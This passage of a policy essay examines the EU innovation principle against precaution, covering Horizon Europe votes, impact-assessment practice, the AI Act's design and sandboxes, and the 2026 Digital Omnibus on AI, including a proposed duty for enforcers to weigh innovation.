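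REACH shows how unreliable estimates can be. Some in the chemical industry had predicted disaster. According to the Commission figures that BEUC cites, the direct costs came to €2.3–2.6 billion, more than the Commission's forecast of €1.7 billion but far less than the estimated health and environmental benefits of €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. Direct costs leave out any products that companies never developed because of the law, which is the loss that supporters of the innovation principle worry about most.

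The same version of the principle cannot be both redundant and biased, because a version that only repeats what officials already do does not change the balance. The redundancy complaint fits the weak form, which Kaivanto reconciles with precaution, and the bias complaint fits the strong forms.

Andy Stirling, a researcher at the University of Sussex, rejects the idea of a balance between innovation and precaution. He describes innovation as "a branching evolutionary process, not a one-track race", in which societies choose a direction as well as a speed. Precaution closes some branches and makes others more attractive. Without it, he argues, the most powerful interests choose the direction and present their preferred branch as progress itself.

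There is some evidence for this. BEUC cites a 2013 report by the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning legal organisation, which found that when new laws restricted phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastics, patents for alternatives jumped. Patents are an imperfect measure, and these do not show what other research the companies gave up. The finding supports Stirling's point about the direction of innovation, but not the broader claim that strict laws increase it overall.

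Rules can also steer innovation badly. Calliess describes how EU street-lighting rules written for older lamps held up energy-efficient LEDs, and lawmakers needed more than two years to change them. Because the obstacle was an outdated technical rule rather than precaution about LEDs, the example supports the case for flexible rules more than the case for a counterweight to precaution.

### The Swiss committee's assessment

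The ECNH report is useful because the committee took no part in the lobbying in Brussels, although it had already defended precaution in a report the year before. The report defines a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and an opportunity as the same calculation for a benefit. Where precaution applies, nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate either, so risks and opportunities cannot yet be weighed against each other. Authorities should keep serious harm unlikely while researchers collect the missing data, including data on the benefits.

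Once the probabilities are known, evaluation replaces precaution. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, choose the option with the greatest expected benefit for everyone. Deontologists, who start from duties, first ask whether the risk to other people is acceptable, and consider the benefits only if it is. Neither approach makes approval easier for a product just because it is innovative. The committee concludes that precaution, properly understood, does not need a second principle.

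This is a good answer to the claim that precaution ignores benefits. It is less convincing on how strict authorities should be while the data come in, since strict measures have costs. ECNH accepts that some promising technologies will become too expensive to develop but does not think this changes its conclusion. Kaivanto's model, by contrast, lets regulators act on rough estimates of probability.

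ECNH also says the innovation principle "would have some justification" if authorities tended to remain precautionary after learning that the risks were acceptable. Critics cite cases of too little precaution. BEUC notes that experts warned about leaded petrol as early as 1925, but companies kept adding lead for decades. It also reports that, according to a Commission review, authorities had never used the precautionary principle to regulate a chemical under REACH. These cases make it hard to describe EU chemicals policy as too precautionary, though they do not rule out excessive caution in other fields.

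### Screening before the public debate

European trade union federations, including the ETUC, warned that the principle could become "a torpedo to sink any regulation before it even reaches the democratic debate". They were worried about timing because officials assess innovation before the Parliament and the Council receive a proposal. An objection at that stage could weaken a workplace safety law before any elected politician had voted on it. *A legal principle of innovation?* (2022), a law journal article, argues more broadly that society's direction on something as broad as innovation is a political question, and that a legal principle could take part of that question away from voters.

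Tool #22 gives officials no power to veto a law, and the Parliament can amend the Commission's proposals. But the Parliament generally cannot propose laws itself, so it has nothing to amend if the Commission never makes a proposal. The unions' concern is therefore reasonable, though hard to test, because few people notice when officials drop a law early. Supporters of the principle have the same difficulty with products that never reach the market. Corporate Europe Observatory names several laws that industry wanted to weaken, but none that the principle had stopped by 2018.

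### The Horizon Europe dispute

In June 2018 the Commission mentioned the innovation principle in both draft laws for Horizon Europe (2021–2027), the main regulation and a more detailed "specific programme". This gave the Parliament a chance to vote on the principle. The Greens/EFA group opposed it in *The "innovation principle" is a regulatory Trojan horse from the industry* (2018), arguing that "innovation" was so vague that officials could use it to hold back any environmental, health or social protection. EPSU (2018), the federation of public service unions, also urged members to reject the "ill defined" principle.

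Three amendments would have deleted the principle. According to Council notes titled *Outcome of the European Parliament's proceedings*, the left-wing GUE/NGL group tabled amendment 189 to the regulation. According to a second note with the same title, GUE/NGL also tabled amendment 294 to the specific programme, and the Greens tabled amendment 298. On 12 December, the day of the vote, the technology industry's trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, used its paper *Horizon Europe* (2018) to ask MEPs to reject all three. It noted that Europe spent only 2% of its GDP on research and innovation, against a target of 3%, and repeated that the principle complemented precaution. It also said the principle "guarantees" that EU policies would not dramatically affect innovation, which a duty to assess effects cannot do.

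The Parliament kept the references. It then adopted its amended version of the regulation by 548 votes to 70, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2021–2027* (2018). Members were voting on an entire research programme, so the majority does not measure support for the innovation principle.

Seventy-three organisations, including Greenpeace, the ETUC and BEUC, tried again to have the principle removed on 11 March 2019, shortly before the negotiations between the Parliament and the Council were due to end. *Last chance to safeguard citizen's protections by removing "Innovation Principle" from Horizon Europe* (2019) noted that a significant number of members had voted for deletion in December. It also said that some had wanted to use the principle to prevent a ban on neonicotinoid pesticides, which harm bees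 and other pollinators. EU governments had nevertheless adopted the ban in May 2018.

The signatories also claimed that the principle would force all new regulation through costly extra impact assessments. This is hard to reconcile with the paper BEUC published eight months later, in which it described assessing innovation as the Commission's normal practice. On 17 April 2019, the Parliament approved the agreement with the Council by 578 votes to 40, as Agence Europe reported, and the principle stayed in the text.

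The final version is recital 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021). Under this recital, research projects that receive EU money should, where it makes sense, both benefit from rules that favour innovation and encourage more such rules, "in line with the innovation principle". The stated aim is to turn the EU's knowledge into innovation faster and more intensively. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and do not themselves create binding duties. This one also concerns research projects and does not call for lawmakers to assess anything. Recital 31 bases the programme's meaning of "innovation" on the Oslo Manual, an international statistical guide with a broad definition that includes social innovation and design. Recital 6 does not define the innovation principle or mention precaution.

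## Whether the principle shaped the AI Act and its amendments

Most of the Commission's impact assessments do not explicitly examine how the planned law would affect innovation. Renda and colleagues reviewed 219 assessments from 2020 to 2025, partly with AI tools, and found that 40 of them (18%) explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, usually without figures. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had reported 35% for 2017–2018. The share seems to have halved soon after the Commission gave research and innovation a full chapter in its toolbox.

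Part of the fall may be because the Board and Renda's team used different criteria when counting. Some of the 219 initiatives probably also had little to do with innovation. But the Board found shortcomings related to innovation in 54 of these assessments, more than the number that covered the subject explicitly.

Officials used some of the principle's other tools a little more often. Foresight or similar methods appear in 66 assessments, mostly as background on long-term trends. Officials used them to shape the baseline or the policy options in at most a fifth of all assessments. Experimentation clauses, pilot schemes or regulatory sandboxes appear in 10–15% of assessments, mainly in digital and financial law.

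Officials did not consistently assess innovation through other checks either. In 2023 the Commission introduced a Competitiveness Check, which also covers innovation, and officials applied it in 29 of the 80 later assessments. In the whole sample, only 13 assessments used research or innovation indicators to analyse competitiveness. About a third included a test of the effects on small firms, but only five linked this to those firms' capacity to innovate.

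One reason is that Tool #22 is not mandatory. Simonelli and Renda's 2019 evaluation had found others, including the lack of an agreed definition and of permanent support for officials. Its recommendations are still largely relevant, according to the new study. The new study proposes a dedicated service to train officials and help them measure effects on innovation. A more radical option it offers is for the Commission to stop applying the principle to individual impact assessments and instead publish regular reports on whole sectors. This would end the law-by-law check that the companies asked for in 2013.

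Andrea Renda co-wrote both evaluations and led the external study behind the AI Act's impact assessment, so he is partly judging policies he helped shape. The Commission's research department, which promotes the principle, commissioned the 2026 study. Neither Renda nor the department had an obvious reason to make the principle look neglected, so the low figures are more credible.

### The AI Act's impact assessment

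The innovation principle should have had a good chance of shaping the AI Act, because the technology changes quickly and officials prepared the law after the toolbox chapter appeared. They compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance could cost another €3,000–7,500. Together, these costs equal between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Like the cost figures for REACH, these estimates leave out products that companies would drop or delay because of the law.

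According to the same memorandum, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and a positive one in March 2021, once officials had substantially revised the text.

The AI Act as adopted follows much of the advice in Tool #22. Its heaviest obligations fall on a limited set of uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and AI in medical devices, and most other systems face few or none. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them without a new law. The requirements mostly specify outcomes, such as a system being accurate enough for its purpose, and European standards bodies write technical standards that give companies one recognised way to comply. Small firms face lower maximum fines. The Act has no sunset clause, but the Commission has to review the list of high-risk uses every year.

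Each member state must also have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. These sandboxes are weaker than the experimentation clauses in Tool #22 because the authorities cannot approve a system that fails the AI Act's requirements. Companies get advice and supervised testing. If they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, they don't face administrative fines, but they remain liable for damage to others. In some cases they may reuse personal data collected for other purposes to develop systems that serve the public interest. For most companies, the main benefit is probably learning what the law requires, as in the innovation deals.

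It is hard to tell how much of this the innovation principle caused. The EU has relied on technical standards in product law since the 1980s, and British financial regulators opened a sandbox in 2016. Renda and colleagues write that even without a dedicated principle, proposing an AI law would have meant measuring how the options affect innovation, but they think the principle adds a more sophisticated approach to designing rules. They also find that sandboxes have spread further in the Commission's work than its other tools, so the AI Act's sandboxes are the most plausible sign of the principle's influence.

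### How precautionary the AI Act is

The think tank ITIF counts the AI Act among the EU's precautionary laws. The best evidence for this is that a company has to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it, even if nobody has shown that the system is harmful. That resembles the reversed burden of proof in some precautionary measures. But such checks are normal in EU product safety law. Makers of toys and lifts also have to show compliance before they sell anything, and the dangers of lifts are quite well understood. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the company carries out the check itself.

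The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Applying this definition requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the harm is, whereas the Swiss committee ECNH reserves precaution for cases where no such estimate is possible.

Under Article 7, before the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how large and how likely the benefits of such systems are, as well as whether they have already caused harm or raised significant concerns. This requirement is close to what Kaivanto calls the weak innovation principle, and unlike Tool #22 it is binding. However, it applies only to later additions, not to the list that the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

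The rules for the largest general-purpose models are more precautionary. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider can contest this, but otherwise must assess and reduce the risks even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Lawmakers were most precautionary about the models that Kaivanto considers too open-ended for a cost-benefit calculation, but they did not ban them. ITIF's label fits these rules much better than those on recruitment software, where discrimination is a known harm.

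### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. The Commission presented it as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens while keeping high standards (European Commission, 2025).

The proposal came with a staff working document but no full impact assessment. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) objected that the Commission's own Better Regulation principles required one. The omission also matters for the innovation principle because officials work through Tool #22's checklist during the impact assessment. The Commission could therefore propose changes in the name of innovation without following its own procedure for estimating their effect on innovation.

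BEUC doubted that the changes would make European businesses more competitive. It expected the companies that already dominate the data industry, which are not European, to gain the most. A proper assessment could have tested this prediction. Renda and colleagues also distinguish the innovation principle from omnibus proposals. They note that these proposals often come with estimates of administrative cost savings, and argue that promoting innovation takes much more than reducing burdens.

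The Parliament and the Council adopted the final law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. According to its preamble, in the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Much of the difficulty therefore came from companies not knowing how to meet the requirements, which is the drawback of flexible rules that Tool #22 warns about. The AI Act had the flexible rules that supporters of innovation usually ask for, but companies were still waiting for the standards they needed to apply them.

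Lawmakers responded by postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission had wanted the transition period to begin only once it had confirmed that standards or other help were available, with the rules applying by these dates at the latest. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, preferred fixed dates. Their draft, the European Parliament's *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening* (2026), gives legal certainty and predictability as the reason. The Commission's version would have adapted better to further delays but would have been harder for companies to plan for.

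Several other changes make compliance easier. Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the official small and medium-sized category, can now use the simplified technical documentation available to smaller firms. More companies can test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The Commission must also specify where it can limit AI Act requirements because another product law already protects people at least as well. It may limit them only if the overall level of protection does not fall, so this change removes duplicate work without exposing the public to more risk.

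The effect on sandboxes is mixed. The AI Office may now open one at EU level and must give smaller companies priority access. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had wanted to require the office to open one, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026). Member states got an extra year, until August 2027, to have their national sandboxes running, so lawmakers delayed one of the AI Act's main supports for innovators as well as its burdens.

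They also made the AI Act stricter in one respect, by banning certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that can easily produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi attributes the result to intense pressure from industry, Germany and their political allies in the Parliament and the Council. It objects that people will wait longer for important safeguards. EDRi acknowledges that the law keeps the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, but worries that organisations will reuse their data protection assessments and overlook other risks.

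### A duty to consider innovation when enforcing the law

During the negotiations, the lobbying paper *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, which appears in the German parliament's lobby register and names no author, supported a new Article 74(15) of the AI Act. The clause would require market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, to consider how their enforcement of the Act affects competitiveness and innovation, and to keep their measures proportionate. The paper calls this an "innovation principle/mandate" and proposes extending it to the AI Office.

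The paper attributes the clause to the Parliament, but neither the position the Parliament adopted on 26 March 2026 nor Kokalari and McNamara's draft of 5 February changes Article 74. The paper probably quotes an intermediate draft, since its version of the ban on sexual images also differs slightly from the one the Parliament adopted.

The European Parliament's adopted position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adds a paragraph to Article 75 stating that the AI Office "shall promote innovation, competitiveness and the protection of fundamental rights". A recital would also have asked national authorities to minimise unnecessary burdens and to keep in mind the AI Act's objectives, which include supporting innovation.

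Neither clause is in the articles of the final law. Under a non-binding recital, authorities should avoid overlapping or inconsistent enforcement "in order to enable AI innovation". Member states must consider the interests and economic viability of small firms when they impose penalties, and the new law extends this requirement to small mid-caps.

| Rule | Who has to act | What they consider | Status |
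| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool #22 | Commission officials preparing a law | Effects of each option on research and innovation | Guidance |
| Article 74(15), as quoted in the lobbying paper | National market surveillance authorities | Effects of enforcement on competitiveness and innovation | Not in the final law |
| Article 75(-1a), in the Parliament's position | AI Office | Innovation, competitiveness and fundamental rights | Not in the final law |
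| Article 99(1), as amended | Member states setting or imposing penalties | Interests and viability of small firms and small mid-caps | Binding |

Lawmakers partly met the paper's other requests. The paper called for a pause of the whole AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules but left the rules for general-purpose models in force. The paper also supported the Parliament's wording of the ban on sexual images. The final version takes safeguards into account, as the paper recommended, but leaves out a sentence that would have protected the development of the underlying capabilities.

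Requiring enforcers to consider innovation works differently from requiring lawmakers to do so. Suppose an authority finds that a company trained its recruitment software on poor data, in breach of the AI Act, and that the software disadvantages older applicants. Lawmakers have already decided that protecting applicants justifies the burden of the data rules. Under Article 74(15), the authority would have to consider the harm to innovation again, for this one company, before ordering a correction or taking the software off the market. Two companies that broke the same rule might then be treated differently because one seemed more innovative.

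The clause would also have given companies an argument in court that Tool #22 probably does not. A company could have challenged an enforcement decision if the authority had ignored a factor the law required it to consider. Authorities would have had to document their reasoning about innovation in each case, and those with few staff might have brought fewer cases as a result.

There are still reasons to want authorities to have a duty to take innovation into account. The argument about unseen losses applies to enforcers as well as to lawmakers. An authority that has examined a product also knows far more about it than lawmakers could have known in advance, so it can better compare the two possible errors in Kaivanto's model. And the duty would not require the authority to put innovation first.

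However, EU market surveillance law already requires authorities to use their powers proportionately. Article 74(15) would mainly have required them to consider competitiveness and innovation as well, without mentioning safety or fundamental rights alongside them. The Parliament's clause was more balanced in this respect, but it would have gone further by requiring the AI Office to promote innovation, not just consider it. The final law makes the office solely responsible for supervising many AI systems from the largest providers, with powers to inspect and fine them. Under the Parliament's clause, the office would also have had a legal duty to promote the competitiveness of the industry it supervises.
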